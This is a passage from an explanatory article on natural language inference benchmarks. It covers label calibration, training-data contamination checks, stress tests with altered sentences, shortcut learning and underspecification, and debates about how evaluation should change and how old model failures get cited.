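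Madaan and colleagues therefore suggest judging models instead by how closely the probability they assign to each label matches the share of people who chose it. If 69 people in 100 say "contradiction" and 31 say "neutral", a model that is 99% sure of "contradiction" is overconfident, even though its answer is scored as correct. By this measure, larger models were closer to people than smaller ones, but all of them were much further from people than two groups of people are from each other.

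### Whether the models have already seen the answers

The benchmarks have been online for years, and language models train on much of the web, so later models may have seen the examples. This is a particular concern for the stress tests because four of them alter MultiNLI's development pairs but keep the old labels. A model that had memorized those pairs and could recognize them despite the changes might pass by recalling the labels rather than by ignoring the distractions.

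Madaan and colleagues searched the training text of their own two models for eight-token sequences from the test examples. They compared accuracy on the whole test set with accuracy on the examples that had little or no overlap. Large parts of SNLI and MultiNLI overlapped with the training text, probably because their premises come from public texts, but this didn't raise the scores. They found almost no overlap for HANS.

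Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, took up the question with newer models and a harsher kind of alteration. They deleted all the nouns from a pair, or all the verbs, or shuffled the words, and measured how much of its ability a model kept. With $s$ for accuracy and $c$ for chance, the share it keeps is

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{altered}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c}.$$

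OLMo 3 32B, for example, fell from 90.8% accuracy on MultiNLI to 73.3% with the nouns removed. Chance is 33.3%, so it kept 40.0 of its 57.5 points above chance, or 70%.

The prompt contained the two sentences and the question "Does the premise entail the hypothesis, contradict it, or neither?", and asked for a one-word answer. Altered text made some models give nearly the same answer every time. With nouns removed from the text, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the MultiNLI items, and by raw accuracy it would have kept only 22%. When the researchers had a model's probabilities, they corrected for this by subtracting each answer's average score before picking the highest, which raised DeepSeek's figure to 49%.

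| Model | MultiNLI accuracy | Kept without nouns | ANLI accuracy | Kept without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8% | 72% | 56.1% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63% | 75.2% | 29% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70% | 61.6% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68% | 51.4% | 14% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47% | 55.6% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% | 71.4% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49% | 57.7% | 25% |
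| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36% | 63.6% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8% | 43% | 77.9% | 38% |

(The ANLI figures are averages over its three rounds. RoBERTa is the base size on MultiNLI and the large size on ANLI.)

Every model kept more on MultiNLI than on ANLI, and all but Grok 4.7 kept more than 1.5 times as much. Grok was also the only model that reasoned before answering, but it answered only 400 items per task, and its figures are uncorrected.

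Memorization is an unlikely explanation for this contrast, because ANLI seems to have leaked into the training text more than MultiNLI did. OLMo's developers publish its training text, and in an earlier version of it the researchers found 72% of the premises from ANLI's first round but only 21% of MultiNLI's. At most 4% of the long hypotheses from either set appeared there, so the leaked material was mostly source texts rather than test items. Exposure also did not help the models handle altered text. Of 80 comparisons between items with and without a premise in that earlier version, 7 showed a reliable difference, some in each direction, and the average difference was less than a point.

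These checks detect only word-for-word copies, and nobody outside the companies knows what GPT-4o or Grok trained on. The checks are decent evidence that leaked text doesn't explain the contrast, but they can't rule out that some models have seen MultiNLI's answers.

### 368 new items

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore wrote items that no model could have seen. They took premises from Wikipedia text that first appeared after 1 September 2026, and had two other language models, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, write hypotheses in two styles. For the MultiNLI style, the prompts contained the original crowdworkers' instructions and some training examples. For the "cue-free" style, the prompts prohibited the best-known cues to the label, such as negation in contradictions. Fourteen volunteers labelled the results without seeing the intended labels, and the researchers kept only items on which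 the labels matched. That left 168 MultiNLI-style items and 148 cue-free items. Another 52 items pair a sentence from a new article with a later revision of that sentence.

The styles differed as planned. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on MultiNLI got 65.5% of the MultiNLI-style items right and 41.9% of the cue-free ones.

If memorization explained why models cope with altered MultiNLI pairs, the models should do no better on new MultiNLI-style items than on the cue-free items. The table shows the share of above-chance accuracy that each model kept, with the figure for MultiNLI-style items first.

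| Model | Accuracy, unaltered | Kept without nouns | Kept with only nouns and verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100.0 / 97.3% | 72 / 47% | 49 / 71% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 99.4 / 98.0% | 75 / 57% | 50 / 62% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 98.2 / 94.6% | 73 / 54% | 59 / 74% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 98.8 / 98.0% | 54 / 45% | 50 / 68% |
| GPT-4o | 98.2 / 94.6% | 60 / 51% | 56 / 69% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.4 / 96.6% | 53 / 49% | 46 / 70% |
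| Mistral Large 3 | 98.2 / 93.2% | 52 / 37% | 42 / 68% |
| Grok 4.7 | 98.2 / 93.9% | 50 / 42% | – |

With nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MultiNLI-style items than on items in the other style. With only nouns and verbs left, the seven models tested kept less of it on the MultiNLI-style items. This second test removes "not", "never" and the other function words that give the label away. The reversal is the most convincing result, because a general difference in difficulty between the two styles would not change direction when different words are removed.

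The agreement among eight models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same few hundred items and some of the gaps are small. Most items also had only one annotator, no annotator was a native English speaker, and the cue-free hypotheses were longer. But the experiment doesn't require knowing what was in the training text, so it is better evidence against memorization than the overlap counts.

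Models don't always need such cues to cope with missing words. On yes/no questions from BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with supporting passages, models kept between 64% and 89% of their above-chance performance without the passages. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute this to the models' prior medical knowledge.

On unaltered items, Grok 4.7 got 71.8% on MultiNLI, less than a fine-tuned RoBERTa from 2019, but 98.2% on new items in the same style and 93.9% on those without the usual cues. Part of the difference arises because the researchers threw out every new item on which a volunteer disagreed with the intended label. MultiNLI kept many such items, and a prompted model has had no chance to learn how the dataset's crowdworkers tended to resolve them.

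## Explanations of why high accuracy and failure coexisted

Part of the answer is arithmetic. Nie and Bansal's encoder labelled 74.2% of the matched MultiNLI pairs correctly, so it got 25.8% wrong. Naik and colleagues attributed 5% of the errors they sampled to antonyms. If that share holds for all its errors, antonyms cost the model

$$0.05 \times 25.8 \approx 1.3 \text{ points}.$$

The same model scored 15.1% on the antonym test. Both scores are possible if few MultiNLI pairs depend on an antonym. If the model failed 85% of such pairs, as it did on the antonym test, they would make up only about 1.5% of the benchmark.

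The 5% comes from five errors in a sample of 100, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, which would lower accuracy by 0.4 to 2.9 points. On the mismatched half, the share was 4%. Numbers accounted for 4% of the errors on both halves, or about 1 point of accuracy.

The arithmetic is a weaker explanation for word overlap, which accounted for 29% of the errors and lowered the model's score by about 7.5 points. The benchmark score did reflect this weakness, though an average can't show which weakness lowered it. Even 1.3 points would have mattered in 2017, when Nie and Bansal's model led Chen and colleagues' by half a point. The rarity of antonyms explains how a model could fail on them and still score well, but not why the models didn't learn them anyway.

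### Two rules with almost the same benchmark score

Consider two toy rules that decide only whether a hypothesis is entailed. The shared-words rule answers "entailed" if at most one word of the hypothesis is missing from the premise. The word-relations rule answers "entailed" if every word of the hypothesis matches a premise word, a synonym of one, or a more general term for one. Here are their answers for the premise "The small museum is closed on Mondays":

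| Hypothesis | Shared-words rule | Word-relations rule | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The museum is closed on Mondays | Entailed | Entailed | Entailed |
| The museum sells postcards | Not entailed | Not entailed | Not entailed |
| The small museum is open on Mondays | Entailed | Not entailed | Not entailed |

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 pairs, and the shared-words rule and the word-relations rule give the same answer on 985 of them, 740 of which they get right. In the other 15 pairs, an antonym replaces one word, as in the last row, and only the word-relations rule gives the right answer. The shared-words rule then scores 74.0% on the benchmark and the word-relations rule 75.5%. On a test made up entirely of such antonym pairs, they score 0% and 100%. If the training data have the same mix as the benchmark, they also contain little evidence that favours one rule over the other.

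*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* describes the general problem. A training procedure is *underspecified* if it could produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. One of its examples is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the number of days $D$ that a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of

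$$\beta - \frac{1}{D},$$

so the early data determine only this difference. A $\beta$ of 0.5 with a $D$ of 5 gives a growth rate of 0.3 per day, and so does a $\beta$ of 0.4 with a $D$ of 10. But in the standard form of the model, infections peak at about 23% of the population in the first case and 40% in the second. More early data of the same kind wouldn't help much in choosing between them.

The paper distinguishes underspecification from *structural* failure, where a model has to use a misleading cue to get the best held-out score. For example, a system for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. Structural failure should produce the same defect every time someone trains the model, whereas underspecification allows the defects to vary. The 100 BERT versions in the paper did vary widely on the stress tests. A version's score on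 one test was also a poor predictor of its score on another, with a rank correlation of about 0.5 between negation and word overlap and close to zero between antonyms and numbers. The versions therefore differed in more than general robustness.

The antonym failures of 2018 don't quite fit either description. They weren't structural, because a model that learned antonyms would have scored slightly higher on MultiNLI, and they weren't erratic, because five of the six encoders scored below 20%. Perhaps several rules were almost equally good and training kept arriving at the same one. The paper notes that changing the random seed reveals only some of the models a training procedure could produce, so a failure that recurs in every run can still be due to underspecification.

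### Why training arrives at the simpler rule

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call a rule a *shortcut* if it does well on held-out data from the same source but fails under other conditions. In their toy experiment, a small network learned to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other places. It had learned to use position, but using shape or counting white pixels (the stars were bigger) would also have worked, and nothing in the training pictures indicated which rule the researchers wanted.

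The shared-words rule is a shortcut in this sense, but it is less accurate during training than position was in the toy experiment. Position always predicted the right answer, while a model that relies on shared words makes a few avoidable mistakes. There must be some reason the model relies on the rule despite those mistakes.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, suggest a possible reason based on *sensitivity*, a term from the theory of Boolean functions for the number of single-feature changes to an input that would change its label. Inference is highly sensitive. For example, replacing "closed" with "open" can turn an entailment into a contradiction. But there are so many possible sentences that a random sample will almost never include two that differ in just one word. The data therefore rarely show a one-word change altering the label, so a rule with low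 sensitivity can fit them. If a learning method favours simple rules, and simple rules tend to have low sensitivity, the method will choose a rule that ignores single-word changes.

Gardner and colleagues argue this informally and don't test it on NLI models, but it fits the word-swapping experiments, in which models often repeated their earlier answer after two words swapped places. SNLI has three hypotheses for each premise, but workers wrote them freely, so they usually differ in many words.

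### Whether a single word should ever predict the label

Gardner and colleagues' main claim is about individual words. They define a *competency problem* as a task in which no single feature carries information about the label. For every feature $x_i$ and every label $y$,

$$p(y \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{\text{number of labels}},$$

which is 1/3 in NLI. They argue that tests of language understanding should meet this condition, because context can always change what a word contributes. Even "amazing" can appear in a negative film review.

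They then model how human habits violate the condition. Imagine that a person draws examples from a balanced source with two labels. Whenever feature $x_i$ comes with label 0, the person rejects the example with probability $r_i$ and draws again. Half of the examples with the feature start out with label 1, and all of those survive. Of the other half, only a share of $1 - r_i$ survives, so

$$p(y = 1 \mid x_i) = \frac{\tfrac12}{\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(1 - r_i)} = \frac{1}{2 - r_i}.$$

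If the person rejects half of these examples, the feature goes with label 1 two-thirds of the time. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't reduce the bias, and it makes small biases easier to detect. For a word that occurs $n$ times in SNLI and goes with some label in a share $\hat p$ of those cases, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{\hat p - \tfrac13}{\sqrt{\tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac23 / n}}.$$

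If 36% of the examples containing a word have the same label, $z$ is 1.8 when the word occurs 1,000 times and 17.9 when it occurs 100,000 times. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words, so after correction for multiple comparisons a word would need a $z$ of about 5 to count as an artifact. Very many words exceeded that threshold, including common ones such as "for" and "to", which appear with the label "neutral" more often than expected.

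To see whether models pick up these weaker associations, they trained ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, on SNLI, then gave it a single word as one sentence and left the other empty. The model gave each label a higher probability for the 50 words with the highest $z$ for that label than for the 50 with the lowest, by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. As they acknowledge, nobody writes such inputs, and the model may treat the same words differently in a full sentence.

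The stress tests differ in how well they meet this standard. Naik and colleagues added "and true is true" to pairs with all three labels, so the word "true" doesn't help predict the label. In the antonym test, every pair is labeled "contradiction", so every word predicts that label perfectly.

Critics object mostly to the claim that every such correlation is spurious. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) shows that words can predict labels even if nobody is biased. Suppose reviewers write equal numbers of positive and negative sentences and use a negation in 10% of each. A sentence with "delicious" is then positive 90% of the time, because "isn't delicious" is rare. The correlation disappears only if reviewers negate half of their sentences. Eisenstein therefore prefers to ask whether changing a feature would change the label. Replacing "delicious" with "greasy" makes a review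 less positive, but replacing "the pizza" with "the sushi" doesn't, so a model that relies on "pizza" is using a spurious cue. Deciding which changes should matter requires knowledge of the task.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing single words across labels isn't enough. For example, a training set might contain four phrases, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Each word occurs once with each label, but a model can still memorize that "very good" is positive and so call "not very good" positive. Balancing the phrases as well would leave nothing to learn. They add that some correlations are knowledge a reader needs, such as that people are usually happy to receive a gift.

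Negation shows how hard it is to separate artifacts from features that an NLI model should use. According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), negation words correlate with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text written under more natural conditions, which makes the correlation look like an artifact. But adding "not" to a hypothesis often changes the correct label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) puts such words in a separate category. The label depends on them, so a model shouldn't learn to ignore them, even though they can't determine the label alone.

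These objections succeed against the general definition, but they weaken the practical point less. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is useful for sorting reviews and object only to using it as evidence of understanding. Stress tests also avoid much of the dispute, because their designers decide in advance which changes should matter. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* distinguishes *invariance tests*, where a change shouldn't affect the answer, from *sensitivity tests*, where a minimal change should. The distraction tests are invariance tests, and the antonym test is a sensitivity test. A model that relies on shared words can fail both kinds, by reacting to "and true is true" and by overlooking "open".

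### The case that the models could not represent the distinction

Some models fail because they can't learn certain distinctions at all, rather than because they happened to learn shortcuts. No training data could teach a bag-of-words model to tell "the doctor visited the lawyer" from "the lawyer visited the doctor". The strongest version of this explanation is that models could do well on the benchmarks even after discarding information they would need elsewhere.

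Among the stress tests, this explanation fits misspellings best. Most of the 2018 encoders lost the meaning of a misspelled word, and inoculation hardly helped. But if lost meaning were the main problem, misspelling only content words (nouns and adjectives) should do more harm than misspelling only function words (such as "the" and "and"), and Naik and colleagues found little difference. Nie and Bansal's model scored 51.1% with misspelled content words and 49.7% with misspelled function words, and the differences for the other three published models were also under 2 points. Naik and colleagues suggest that many content words are names for which the models have no vector anyway. Alternatively, an odd vector may disrupt the whole sentence representation, whichever word it replaces.

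The diagnosis doesn't explain the failures on the word-overlap and negation tests, where ESIM recovered most of its accuracy after a hundred examples. It also doesn't explain why ESIM recognized some antonyms and missed others.

### The case that the training data never required it

Training adjusts a model to reduce its errors on the training data. If learning that "open" excludes "closed" would prevent very few of those errors, training does little to teach it, and the model's failure on a test of it is evidence more about the dataset than about the network.

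This explanation fits the antonym test best, and it makes a more specific prediction than most rival explanations. It predicts that models will recognize the word pairs they saw in contradictions during training and miss the rest. This is roughly what happened on both the antonym test and the Breaking NLI set.

However, the encoders still failed on most of the antonym pairs that did occur in training contradictions. BERT's results are also difficult for this diagnosis to explain, because BERT did well on the Breaking NLI set after fine-tuning on MultiNLI alone, presumably because of pre-training. One could widen the diagnosis to cover all the text a model has seen, but it would then explain too much, since almost any failure could be due to something missing from the data.

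It also doesn't explain much about why a model prefers one adequate rule to another. Linzen (2020), in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, notes that BERT can learn to use word order in NLI if it trains on enough examples where order matters, but otherwise tends to rely on simpler cues. People would probably assume from the start that sentence structure matters, and Linzen thinks it would be hard to persuade them to ignore it. The same dataset can therefore be sufficient for one learner but not another.

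### The case that the tests measured something else

There are three versions of this diagnosis, and they fit different tests.

The most serious complaint about the word-overlap and negation tests is that their text is unnatural. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that people expect each other to say no more than is needed. A reader with that expectation will look for a point in the added phrase "and true is true", and might reasonably decide that the hypothesis now claims something new. On this view, a model that answers "neutral" is marked wrong for having learned how people write.

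But the people who checked the labels mostly ignored the phrase, and only two of 100 sampled sentences were ungrammatical, for reasons unrelated to the added text. The repetition experiment with XLNet is also hard to reconcile with this complaint, because five copies of the phrase are stranger than one but did much less harm.

**Labelling conventions** matter most on the GLUE diagnostic set, whose labels rely less than MultiNLI's on the assumption that two sentences describe the same event. This difference can explain some confusion between "neutral" and "contradiction", but not the scores below zero on restrictive modifiers and disjunction. In those categories, models probably answer "entailment" when the hypothesis doesn't follow under any convention.

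A skewed label mix can make a high score misleading, as on the Breaking NLI set. It doesn't explain the very low scores on antonyms, because the models were trained on balanced labels.

### How evaluation should change

Linzen blames the standard way of measuring progress, in which researchers pre-train a model on as much text as they like, fine-tune it on a dataset, and test it on held-out examples from that dataset. This rewards models for picking up any regularity in the data, including accidental ones. It also doesn't account for how much text a model needed. By Linzen's estimate, BERT was trained on 3.3 billion words and T5 on about 130 billion, while a person encounters fewer than 100 million before adulthood.

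Linzen wants to supplement or replace such tests with *normative evaluation*, which uses controlled examples written by experts to specify how a system ought to behave. Linzen recommends that researchers not fine-tune on these examples, since even careful ones may contain patterns that a model can exploit, and that they report results for each linguistic phenomenon. GLUE came with expert-written diagnostic examples, but Linzen finds it discouraging that few people paid attention to anything except the headline score.

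Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, agree that the standard benchmarks no longer work but want to repair them. They say expert-written sets like the GLUE diagnostic set and the NLI stress tests are useful for studying particular failures, but would steer the field towards phenomena that researchers already find interesting if used as general benchmarks. They instead want held-out tests that cover the full range of language in a domain, have reliable labels, are large enough to detect real improvements, and discourage social bias.

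They are more critical of test sets made up of examples that some model got wrong. Any model that makes mistakes would score zero on a collection of its own mistakes, so a low score reveals little about its ability. A new model can also do well on such a set just by making different mistakes from the old one. This criticism applies strongly to ANLI but only weakly to the NLI stress tests, because Naik and colleagues chose the tests' topics by studying one model's errors but didn't select individual examples that the model had failed.

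Bowman and Dahl's approach would be expensive. They estimate that detecting an improvement in accuracy from 80% to 81% takes a few thousand test examples, and from 98% to 98.1% about a hundred times as many. Writing 500,000 examples and having ten people label each would cost over $1 million, even on optimistic assumptions. A targeted test is a far cheaper way to find rare weaknesses. The antonym test has about 1,600 pairs in each half, and it exposed a failure that affects MultiNLI accuracy by only about a point. But a targeted test can reveal only the weaknesses its designers thought to look for, so the two approaches seem more complementary than the papers suggest.

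### Citing old failures as current limits

The stress-test scores of 2018 come from models that researchers replaced within a year. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), Bowman argues that the field often forgets this, and that some researchers overcorrect for hype by presenting the failures of old or weak models as limits of current ones.

Bowman's main example is a 2017 experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who added distracting sentences to passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. The experiment helped inspire the NLI stress tests. The table gives F1 scores on the original test and the harder of two altered versions. F1 measures the overlap between a model's answers and the correct ones.

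| Model | Year | Original | With distracting sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet (several copies combined) | 2017 | 81 | 39 |
| BERT (base) | 2018 | 87 | 64 |
| XLNet (base) | 2019 | 89 | 69 |

Within two years, models closed about half the gap to a perfect score on the altered version, yet later papers kept citing the 2017 result without mentioning which models had failed. The problem goes beyond one experiment. Bowman sampled ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed pre-trained models. Five studied only BERT, and none studied a model released after summer 2019. Readers of the latest literature will therefore compare the successes of new models with the weaknesses of old ones.

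Bowman warns that companies that see a system working well will stop listening to researchers who insist that it understands nothing, even when the same researchers have accurate warnings about harm. Bowman also argues that society can't prepare for the effects of more capable systems if experts underestimate existing ones. Bowman proposes that anyone reporting a failure state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model.

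One statement Bowman criticizes is Linzen's claim, citing Jia and Liang, that "current deep learning systems" behave unpredictably on data unlike their training data. The criticism is fair about that citation but incomplete, because Linzen's sentence also cites the HANS experiments of McCoy and colleagues, who had tested BERT less than two years after its release. Those experiments support the claim much better, though T5 was already available and, as Linzen reports, scored over 20 points higher than BERT on SuperGLUE.

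The lowest antonym scores came from sentence encoders, and transformers later did far better, so those scores shouldn't be cited as a limit of today's language models. But some other weaknesses persisted in newer models. A tautology at the end of the hypothesis still misled the first transformers, and some models still had trouble comparing quantities in 2025. Each weakness therefore has to be tested again on each new kind of model.
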